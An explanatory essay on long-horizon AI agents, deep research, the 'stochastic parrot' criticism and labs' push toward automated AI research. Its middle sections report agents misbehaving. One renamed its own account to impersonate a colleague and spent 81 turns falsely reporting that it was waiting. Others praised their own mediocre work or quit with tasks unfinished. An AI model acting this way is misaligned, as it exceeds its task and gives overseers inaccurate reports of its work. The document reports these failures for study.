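# Long-horizon tasks and deep research as the goal of AI reasoning systems

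## Long tasks, deep research and reasoning models: the basic ideas

A long-horizon task is a piece of work with many steps that depend on one another, so it can't be split into independent short tasks. Examples include debugging a large program, answering a question from hundreds of sources, and taking a scientific project from a first idea to a result. AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic now build systems for this kind of work. Each system is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Critics have long doubted that such prediction amounts to reasoning. Long tasks are relevant to this doubt because one might expect a system that only produces plausible next steps to go wrong somewhere in a job with several hundred steps.

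### From next-word prediction to agents

A language model takes text and gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model learns to predict tokens during pre-training, when developers feed it enormous amounts of text and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, to make the tokens that came next in that text more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

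Suppose a company's booking program shows some customers the wrong day for their appointment, and someone pastes the complaint and a page of code into an ordinary language model. The model will immediately write a fix. The guess may well be right, because dates that are off by a day often come from a faulty time-zone conversion, and the model's training text contains many such cases. But the model has not run the program or looked at the rest of the code.

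A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes while working on a problem. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so later steps can build on earlier ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mainly by reinforcement learning (which makes successful behaviour more likely), to work through a problem before answering. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) dates the shift to reasoning models from 2024 onward, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two models' answers to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The plain model answered "sugar cube" and then invented a justification for every line. The reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and correctly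 chose the coffee bean, though its comparison was muddled in places. For the booking program, a reasoning model might consider several causes before proposing a repair, but it still could not inspect the program.

An agent, which is a model that software runs in a loop, can do this. The model chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model its instructions, and the model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the text and calls the model again, until a reply contains no request. In the booking case, the agent lists the files, runs the program's tests, reads an error, opens the file it points to, edits that file and tests again. One pass through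 the loop is a turn. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, answering a question about which files exist takes two or three turns, while changing a login module and its tests can involve dozens of tool calls.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. It can determine whether a job succeeds. An engineer at Anthropic twice asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a program for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once inside a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, a builder and a tester. The single agent's game did not respond to the player's input. The game from the scaffolded run was playable, but that run cost more than twenty times as much. This is only one pair of runs, but it is a reason to credit results on long tasks to the model and its scaffold together. Their relative contributions also change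 over time. When a stronger model came out, the same engineer removed part of the scaffold because it was no longer necessary.

A model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the amount of text it can handle at one time. Every command and its output add to that text, so a long job can fill the window. The scaffold usually deals with this by replacing the record with a summary, which may leave something out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it is hard to know which details later turns will need. Still, a scaffold that summarises well can let a model with a small window complete a long task, so the size of the window is not the same as the ability to do long tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say that researchers confuse three properties: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and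 whether a system keeps information from one session to the next.

### What makes a task long

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, distinguishes long tasks from short tasks repeated many times. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them side by side. Searching ten million words for a few hidden items can be divided in the same way. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

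In the booking program, the agent corrects the time-zone conversion and the right day appears on the screen. But the reminder emails now go out a day early, because an earlier programmer had made the email code subtract a day to cancel the old error. Nobody could have handed the email fault to a colleague at the start, because the emails looked fine until the agent made its first repair.

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) make this idea measurable with two terms from parallel computing. The work of a task is the number of operations it needs when the state of the system is known in advance. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before it can choose the commands for the next. To estimate depth, they tell an agent its turn limit, enforce it, and look for the smallest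 limit at which the agent still succeeds. They used this method to audit 734 tasks from six existing collections. Of the 296 machine-generated tasks that their reference model solved, 94% needed no more than three turns, and in many the agent issued every command at once without reading any output. These tasks involve plenty of work, but they are more like the thousand separate problems than like debugging.

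Depth was also modestly related to difficulty. Among 105 tasks that people had written or reviewed, deeper ones tended to have lower pass rates when the researchers held work constant (a rank correlation of −0.31). The number of turns a model took without a limit had no such relation to pass rates when they held depth constant.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, define a task's horizon as the fewest actions an ideal solver would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones under $200 on a website, for instance, takes eight. They agree with METR that a simple task doesn't become long because an agent spends fifty actions failing at it. But they also lengthen some of their test tasks by joining independent ones into a single workflow, which on METR's definition adds length only to the extent that the parts interfere with each other. Readers can therefore infer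 little from a benchmark's "long-horizon" label until they know how its makers built the tasks.

### Human time, running time and number of steps

The length of a task can refer to three quantities, which can differ for the same task. One is the time that a human expert would need. METR uses this to define a model's time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which the model has a given probability of success, usually 50% or 80%. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions; they often write code in one go and have less to look up. The human expert is assumed to be a skilled professional who is new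 to the project. Someone who has maintained the booking program for years might find the email fault in minutes.

Running time depends heavily on the system. When OpenAI launched its deep research product, OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave a running time of 5 to 30 minutes for work that, by the company's account, would take a person many hours. On a set of 105 deep tasks that Huang and colleagues built themselves, successful runs by GPT-6.1 Sol took about 34 turns and 6 minutes. Successful runs by MiMo-V2.6-Flash, an open model from Xiaomi, took about 62 turns and 46 minutes. (The two models did not pass exactly the same tasks, so part of the gap may lie there.)

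An agent can take many steps and accomplish little. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes to its environment, both wrong.

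### What a long task demands

Unlike a short question, the complaint about the booking program requires the agent to choose subgoals: reproduce the fault, find where the date changes, and only then change the code. The order can matter a great deal, as in Wang, Bai and colleagues' example of a database agent that deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data. Across more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, they found that planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. They tested GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, which newer models have since replaced, so the proportions have probably changed.

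The agent also has to keep track of the state of the task. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), this state contains the requirements to satisfy, the actions completed, the things produced and the facts discovered. For the booking program, it would include the fact that nobody has tested the emails since the last edit. Anthropic's engineer observed that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills.

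Long tasks also require agents to notice when something has gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures don't measure how often agents miss their errors in general, but they do suggest that missing information was not the main problem. Anthropic's engineer found a related weakness in agents asked to grade their own work, which they praised confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate agent acting as judge was also lenient at first, but was easier to make strict.

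Agents need to recover from errors as well as avoid them, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long run. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts from this observation and proposes returning the run to an earlier state. This helps only with some errors. Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo changes it has made elsewhere, such as renaming an account. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

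Last, an agent has to know when to stop. In the loop that Bolin describes, the run normally ends when the model sends a message instead of a tool request, so the model's own output determines when the work ends. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of business tasks. At larger workloads, they more often submitted unsuccessful answers with much of the work undone and tool calls still available. The cause of early stopping can be specific to a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 largely no longer did this. Agents can also continue for too long, as did the one that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner.

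### Software work and deep research

Much of the work on measuring long tasks uses software tasks. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It chooses verifiable tasks, meaning ones that a program can score, for example by checking whether tests pass.

Deep research is the other main kind of long task. A system answers a question by repeatedly searching, reading, checking and revising, and produces a report with sources. Companies use the same name for products that do this. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) formally defines it by two conditions. The question must require many pieces of information, and finding, processing or combining them must take non-trivial reasoning. The paper sets the threshold for non-trivial, somewhat arbitrarily, at more than ten minutes of an expert's time. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the process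 as a series of actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), each of which updates the plan and the evidence gathered so far. Simpler systems fetch some documents and answer from them directly.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the system had to name the nano-compound studied in a certain 2012 article, which was identified only as the one in a set of conference papers that did not mention plasmons. The system searched for the set, inferred that a page had probably blocked it, looked for a cached copy, found candidates that did mention plasmons and changed its search terms. This process is much like debugging. The question had a single short answer to check against, but a full report does not. Weighing the sources well and not leaving out the important one is partly a judgement task, meaning a task whose quality has no quick automatic check.

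### Pattern matching and the two open questions

Pattern matching here means producing an answer because a problem resembles training examples, so success drops when the problem's surface details change, even if the solution method stays the same. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines this precisely. For example, a learner might see questions about people's relatives in which "Anna's mother" and "Ben's mother" always lead to the same answer, with the same birthplace and the same employer. If it has also seen the age of Anna's mother, it can give the age of Ben's mother by swapping one phrase for the other. The questions it can reach by such safe substitutions form its coverage, and a learner that relies on substitution alone has no basis for answering questions outside it.

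The plain model's first guess about time zones could be useful pattern matching. The email fault looks different, since it depends on a quirk of this one program and on a repair the agent made a few minutes earlier. But a sceptic could reply that running the tests, reading the error and looking where it points are all familiar routines, and that training may have made chains of them a common pattern too. So it is still unclear whether success on long tasks shows something other than pattern matching. How far present success extends is a separate question, because a system might reason well on tidy problems and still be of little use in an office. METR (2026) points out that its own tasks are self-contained, while most of the months-long tasks that people do require collaboration.

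The evidence varies in kind and strength. Arguments about language and meaning, the best known being the "stochastic parrot" criticism of 2021, concern what a text predictor could learn in principle. Laboratories' statements are good evidence of their goals but weaker evidence of their achievements. Theoretical results place limits on what a model can compute and on how fast errors add up, under assumptions that real agents may not meet. Controlled experiments test for pattern matching most directly, by changing a problem's surface details and checking whether the model still solves it, but they mostly use short puzzles. Studies of model internals look for the computation behind an answer, usually only a small part of it. Benchmarks measure longer tasks under fixed conditions, while records of real work cover messier tasks, often done with human help. When a model solves a mathematical problem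 that had been open for decades, it cannot have copied the solution from its training text, although it may have combined methods found there.

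## The stochastic parrot criticism and what it claims

The argument behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" predates the phrase. In 2018, researchers argued at length on Twitter over whether a machine could learn what language means from text alone, and *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the later papers back to that exchange. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made a formal argument that it could not. They were objecting to claims that then-prominent models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood what they read.

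### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker might use e to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same in every context. Someone who hears "Open the window!" knows the conventional meaning and combines it with what they know about the room and the speaker. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as the paper's examples of bank accounts and computer file systems.

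They then argue that a system trained only on form doesn't get enough signal to learn either relation, however much text it sees. Similar arguments had been made before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that calls the field deeply divided on the matter, begins with John Searle's story of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese, and then discusses Stevan Harnad's comparison with learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Searle's story concerns a finished system, while Bender and Koller are more interested in how a system learns and whether it could learn meaning in the process.

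Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics. It eventually learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

As long as A sends small talk, O can probably pass as B, because its replies only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with any object, so it sends a reply B used to give to similar-looking messages: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making them into a weapon. O has nothing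 useful to send. GPT-2 returned "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

In the story, O lacks meaning by definition, because it has never had access to the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller also predict that this lack will eventually show in what O writes. That prediction has held up poorly, since a current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. Chatbots have far more text about bears than O, which had only two islanders to listen to, but Bender and Koller expressly deny that the amount of text matters. They argue that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply.

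Bender and Koller also propose a stricter test using the programming language Java. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the result. Here they take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They admit that the test is ridiculous, and their point is that it requires exactly what the training data lacks.

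Colleagues had replied that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that specify what code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They call this partial grounding. Their argument was always limited to systems trained on form alone, and they also exempt systems that learn from photographs, interaction or data that marks how two texts relate in meaning.

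### What the 2021 paper said

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Most of the paper is about subjects other than meaning. They worry about energy use, citing a training procedure that emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also worry that web text over-represents some people. For example, OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from links on Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users in a 2016 survey were men. Bender and her colleagues want developers to collect only as much data as they can document. They also think researchers were wasting effort on beating tests of language understanding that models could pass by exploiting accidental cues.

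Bender and colleagues use the term "stochastic parrot" in a passage about how readers interpret text. Readers form a partial picture of who wrote a text and what the writer meant, even when nobody wrote it. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model produces text without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. It stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". In a footnote, they suggest distinguishing real intent from imitation by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

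Bender has since explained the wording in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview recorded in October 2024. She says the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, which undoubtedly has some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, so the criticism was not that models copy their training text word for word. She also recalls that she and her co-authors felt they were on thin ice. In late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems, such as speech transcription, and few people used them to write.

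Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the 2021 paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and another making a claim about meaning that is either irrelevant or wrong. The separation is useful even to someone who rejects Gyges's verdict, because the figures on energy use and on who uses Reddit don't depend on whether a model understands anything.

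### Four claims under one phrase

People now use "stochastic parrot" for at least four claims, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

Bender and Koller's own claim is that a model trained on form alone has no access to meaning. A text-only model would count against this claim if it passed a test that the claim's defenders had agreed in advance was sensitive enough, such as running unfamiliar programs after training on bare code. The agreement has to come first because a critic who can say after every success that the task didn't require understanding is no longer making a prediction. Bender and Koller consider a model that is trained on separate texts in two languages and learns to translate as accurately as one trained on matched translations. They allow that this would seem to contradict them, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding.

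The stochastic parrot claim about meaning applies only to models trained solely to predict text. The models behind today's agents have also had reinforcement learning, and many have trained on images, so their success on long tasks can't refute the claim. For the same reason, nobody can use the claim to show that these particular systems lack meaning.

A second claim is that models are trained only to predict words. Whether this is true depends on how developers trained the model, so its performance on long tasks isn't evidence either way. The claim is true of a model that has only been pre-trained and false of a reasoning model. People often infer from it that a system trained to predict words can't do anything more interesting. That inference needs a separate argument, because a training objective determines how a system is scored but doesn't specify what the system has to learn to score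 well.

The criticism also claims that models' outputs recombine what was in their training data. This can be tested if it means that models succeed by pattern matching, but not if it only means that they reuse words, since every English sentence does that. Altered problems are the best test of pattern matching. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a related experiment, with tasks resembling invented languages, in which models had to go against familiar word patterns to follow an instruction's meaning. Across three families of rules, the models shifted towards the meaning, including those with only pre-training, though familiar patterns still influenced them. The paper doesn't claim that the models have human-equivalent understanding, and a defender of the octopus argument could add that rules about words don't connect those words to anything outside language. But the result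 is evidence against the view that surface statistics explain everything these models do.

Long tasks bear on the claim about recombination. The 2021 passage describes the stitching as haphazard, and Bender said in the interview that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". Successful runs on Huang and colleagues' deep tasks lasted for dozens of turns, which is too long to put down to something like luck. Bender probably means that the model is built to produce likely words and that truth is a side effect. That is compatible with a long run of successes if likely words and correct actions coincide very often, but the coincidence would then need explaining. Familiar routines could be part of the explanation.

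The remaining claim is that fluent text misleads its readers. Evidence against it would have to come from studies showing that readers trust machine-written text about as much as it deserves. An agent completing a long task doesn't show this, and long tasks may make the problem worse. A false sentence in a short answer is fairly easy to check, but checking is harder in a deep research report, which may contain hundreds of sentences and rely on dozens of sources. The agent that spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner produced reasonable-sounding text throughout. Bender and colleagues give an older example from machine translation, in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Better systems will make fewer such errors, but readers still won't be able to tell from the fluency of the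 text where the remaining ones are.

### The restatements of 2026

In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell published "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot", which applies the phrase only to language models, not to whole AI systems. Emily Bender published her own update that year, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". In a January article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech or generate text are separate systems built for separate purposes, even where they share components. If so, calling "AI" a parrot would make little sense.

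Salvaggio (2026) applies the same limit in *🎯🦜*, a line-by-line reading of the 2021 passage that draws on Mitchell's piece. On this reading, the passage describes what a model's text is based on and doesn't cover the other software built around the model.

Applying the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to the language model is faithful to the original texts, which define such a model by its training on string prediction. It also lets a critic credit part of an agent's success to the scaffold and the tools. Sometimes that is right, as with the video-game program that Anthropic's engineer asked for. But the model still chooses each command, and it makes many of the choices that make a long task hard. The restriction therefore doesn't settle the harder question of whether the phrase describes the model accurately.

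Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject updating the criticism as models improve. They argue that both those who dismiss language models with some version of the parrot criticism and those who soften the critique as performance improves miss the issue, which is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They ask what people lose when statistical pattern matching replaces the iterative, grounded processes that make up thinking. They also ask who is harmed when companies present AI as infrastructure and it displaces labour, particularly cognitive and caring work done by women.

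The critics have a strong point about social harm. A model that finishes a week's work in an hour may displace more labour than one that fails at it, so a higher score doesn't answer that concern. They also assume that models work by statistical pattern matching, but some kinds of performance can test that assumption more than they allow. Continued success when a problem's surface details change is better evidence about the mechanism than a higher score on familiar problems, which tells us little.

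### Whether prediction requires a model of what the text describes

One reply to the critics is that good prediction can force a system to represent the things a text is about. Consider a recorded computer session in which someone creates a folder, moves three files into it, deletes one and asks for a list. The next line of the recording lists the two remaining files. A system could repeat that line from memory if it had seen the same session before, but over many sessions with new names and sequences of commands, the reliable way to predict the list is to keep track of the files.

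Bender and Koller argue that O must eventually fail because it can't store an answer to every possible message. The same premise also supports this reply. If a model answers new messages correctly, one can argue that it can't have stored the answers, so it must be doing something else. What it does may still fall short of meaning. Bender and Koller accept that networks capture aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, but call this a weak reflection of actual meaning.

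The reply establishes only that a network trained on prediction can have a model of the files. Training rewards whatever predicts well, and shortcuts often do. Bender and Koller cite work on BERT, which had scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Its score fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated, so that tell-tale words no longer gave the answer away. Studies of a given network's internals are needed to determine whether it has such a model.

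*Language Models Model Language* (2025) instead rejects the standard of "grounded meaning", which it says only particular linguistic theories require. It prefers the linguist Mańczak's view that language is the totality of texts. That view disposes of the octopus thought experiment, but the paper also concludes that language models are imperfect tools because they model only language. Someone waiting for a working booking program could read that as agreement with Bender.

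### Whether running code counts as grounding

A second reply is that agents aren't confined to text as O was, because they run programs, read errors and try again. Salvaggio considers a similar case, a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left, and doubts that this changes much, because the train's status reaches the model as text, like any other prompt, and the model responds with more text.

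That is true of the channel, but the octopus argument depends on what comes through it. Bender and Koller say that O's position is hopeless without some means of forming hypotheses about the intents behind the messages and testing them. O only eavesdrops until it cuts the cable. A test result, unlike an overheard message, depends on what the agent has just done and how the machine behaves, so it can show that the agent was wrong. An octopus that could order a catapult built and then learn by telegraph whether the coconut flew would still receive only text, but it would be much better able to find out which instructions work.

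Running code therefore counts as grounding for programs, by the critics' own definition. If a program's meaning is the function from inputs to outputs, each run supplies one input with its output, which the code alone does not. The grounding is partial because a few runs leave most inputs untried. An agent that reads a failed test gains new information for its current task, but its weights stay the same. Since Bender and Koller's argument concerns learning, a full answer to it requires training in which such results change the weights.

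Running the code also shows what the program does, which may not be what anyone wanted. After the first repair to the booking program, a test of the appointment page would pass even though customers were getting their reminders a day early. A test for the emails would catch this, but somebody has to decide that reminders should arrive on the same day as before, which is a judgment about the customers' intent. Under Bender and Koller's definition, understanding the complaint means recovering this intent, which a compiler cannot supply.

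This reply is weaker for deep research. A search tool mostly returns pages that other people wrote, which in Bender and Koller's terms is more form. Comparing two pages can expose a contradiction, and opening an official record is better than guessing what it contains. But the system usually cannot act on the subject of its report and observe the result, as an agent can by running a program.

### What a second training objective changes

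The last reply is that reinforcement learning adds another objective to prediction. In the interview, Bender described a language model as always working with what's a likely next word. A reasoning model still picks likely words, but after training on problems with automatic checks, a word's probability depends partly on which attempts passed, as well as on what people tend to write. Where the check runs a program, the training includes the signal from outside the text that the octopus lacked. How much this adds to what the model had already learned in pre-training is disputed.

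*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) builds on this change. It argues that models can learn reasoning as a behaviour, by imitating people who reason successfully and then refining the imitation. It also argues that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances. It therefore argues for retiring the metaphor for these models, but concedes that even very advanced models still lack a firm tie to the truth, and that the metaphor fits them in this respect.

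How well this reply works depends on the reward. Passing tests is a fair stand-in for correct code, so for verifiable tasks like this the second objective does answer the claim that training is only word prediction. Judgement tasks have no such check, so developers often use people's ratings of the answers. Salvaggio, though sympathetic to the 2021 paper, thinks this kind of training makes it hard to accept the passage's denial of any model of the reader's state of mind. A whole industry now adjusts the text to an imagined reader. However, if raters can't tell a sound research report from one that merely reads well, training will reward both, and the model may get better at producing the fluent but unsound text that the 2021 paper warned about.

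## Why AI laboratories made long tasks the goal

Research is full of judgement tasks, yet AI laboratories have made it one of the main things they want language models to do. Their statements are better evidence of this aim than of whether the systems work, because outsiders can rarely see the data behind them. METR (2026) faced this problem when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

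### OpenAI's path to an automated researcher

OpenAI launched its deep research product in February 2025, presenting it both as a tool for knowledge workers and as a step towards AI that produces new science. In a livestream that October, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set target dates for the larger aim. The Information reported that Pachocki forecast systems able to do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. It also cited this aim as one reason OpenAI had concentrated so heavily on coding, because models need to code to run experiments.

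Pachocki discussed the project in a March 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that it had become OpenAI's "North Star" for the next few years. Pachocki imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work indefinitely and stay coherent as people do. The intern would be a more modest system, for tasks "that would take a person a few days" (quoted from the interview by The Decoder). Pachocki had not even used autocomplete a year earlier, but models were now taking a weekend to finish experiments that used to require a week of coding. The Decoder reported that Pachocki still would not let a model "take the reins and design the whole thing".

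On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal, according to its own measurements. It defined a research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined the term, taken the measurements and published the result.

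The definition is also fairly easy to meet. "Well-defined" leaves out deciding which questions are worth asking, and "under human direction" allows a person to step in when the agent goes wrong. Neither phrase appears in the description The Decoder quoted in March. Human interns also work under direction on other people's questions, so the name is reasonable. But OpenAI could meet this goal without a system that finishes several days of work alone.

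Most of the figures that OpenAI published measure how much its staff use agents, apart from some success rates on researchers' tasks. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the second figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. Time that an agent spends waiting for a person would presumably count towards it. Attendance fell during 2026 at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is more persuasive evidence that agents are useful, because people don't usually give up a source of help unless they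 have found another.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic treats automated research more as a threshold to watch for than as a target. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November 2026, the company warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it has probably done so already.

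Anthropic differs less from OpenAI in practice than the wording suggests. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic has described Claude as increasingly helping to build its own successors.

Google has shown its interest in long tasks mainly through products. It launched a deep research tool in December 2024, before OpenAI did. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google used to speed up part of the training of its Gemini models. Such products show where a company is putting effort, but releasing them doesn't commit it to a date or a level of ability.

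### The reasons for the goal

Much of the work that businesses pay for takes a long time. The owner of the booking program wants correct appointments and reminders, and a good first guess about time zones leaves most of that job to a programmer. Companies that charge by the amount of text a model handles also earn more from an agent that works all afternoon than from a chatbot that answers once. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that sales to businesses now made up most of the company's revenue (EconoTimes, 2026). Neither fact shows how much of this revenue comes from long tasks, but businesses are the customers most likely to have them.

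Scientific research is a long task. According to OpenAI, AI researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fit the winning idea into a main training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay all the others. A laboratory can't assign the steps to separate workers at the start, because the result of one experiment often determines the next one. A model that only answers short questions can help with such a project but can't carry it out. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper and contribute to alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and to defences against dangerous systems.

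Short tests have also become less useful to the laboratories. When every strong model answers nearly every question correctly, developers can't tell from the score whether a change helped. Longer tasks give models more chances to fail, but even these are becoming too easy. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. This gives laboratories a reason to build longer tests, but it is little evidence that anyone needs those particular tasks done.

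The most ambitious reason is that AI that can do AI research might speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An internal OpenAI model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the weights at each step. After the method became public, a series of record-breaking entries drew on it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Most decisions about training a large model, however, lack the quick, exact score that this contest provides.

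### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

The best outside evidence on this last reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen of its staff, but did not try the unreleased models itself.

The central result in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

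The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR added models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and METR said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

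METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR had no control, such as a second Anthropic doing the same research without AI. It compared the company with its own past, during which its staff, methods and models all changed together.

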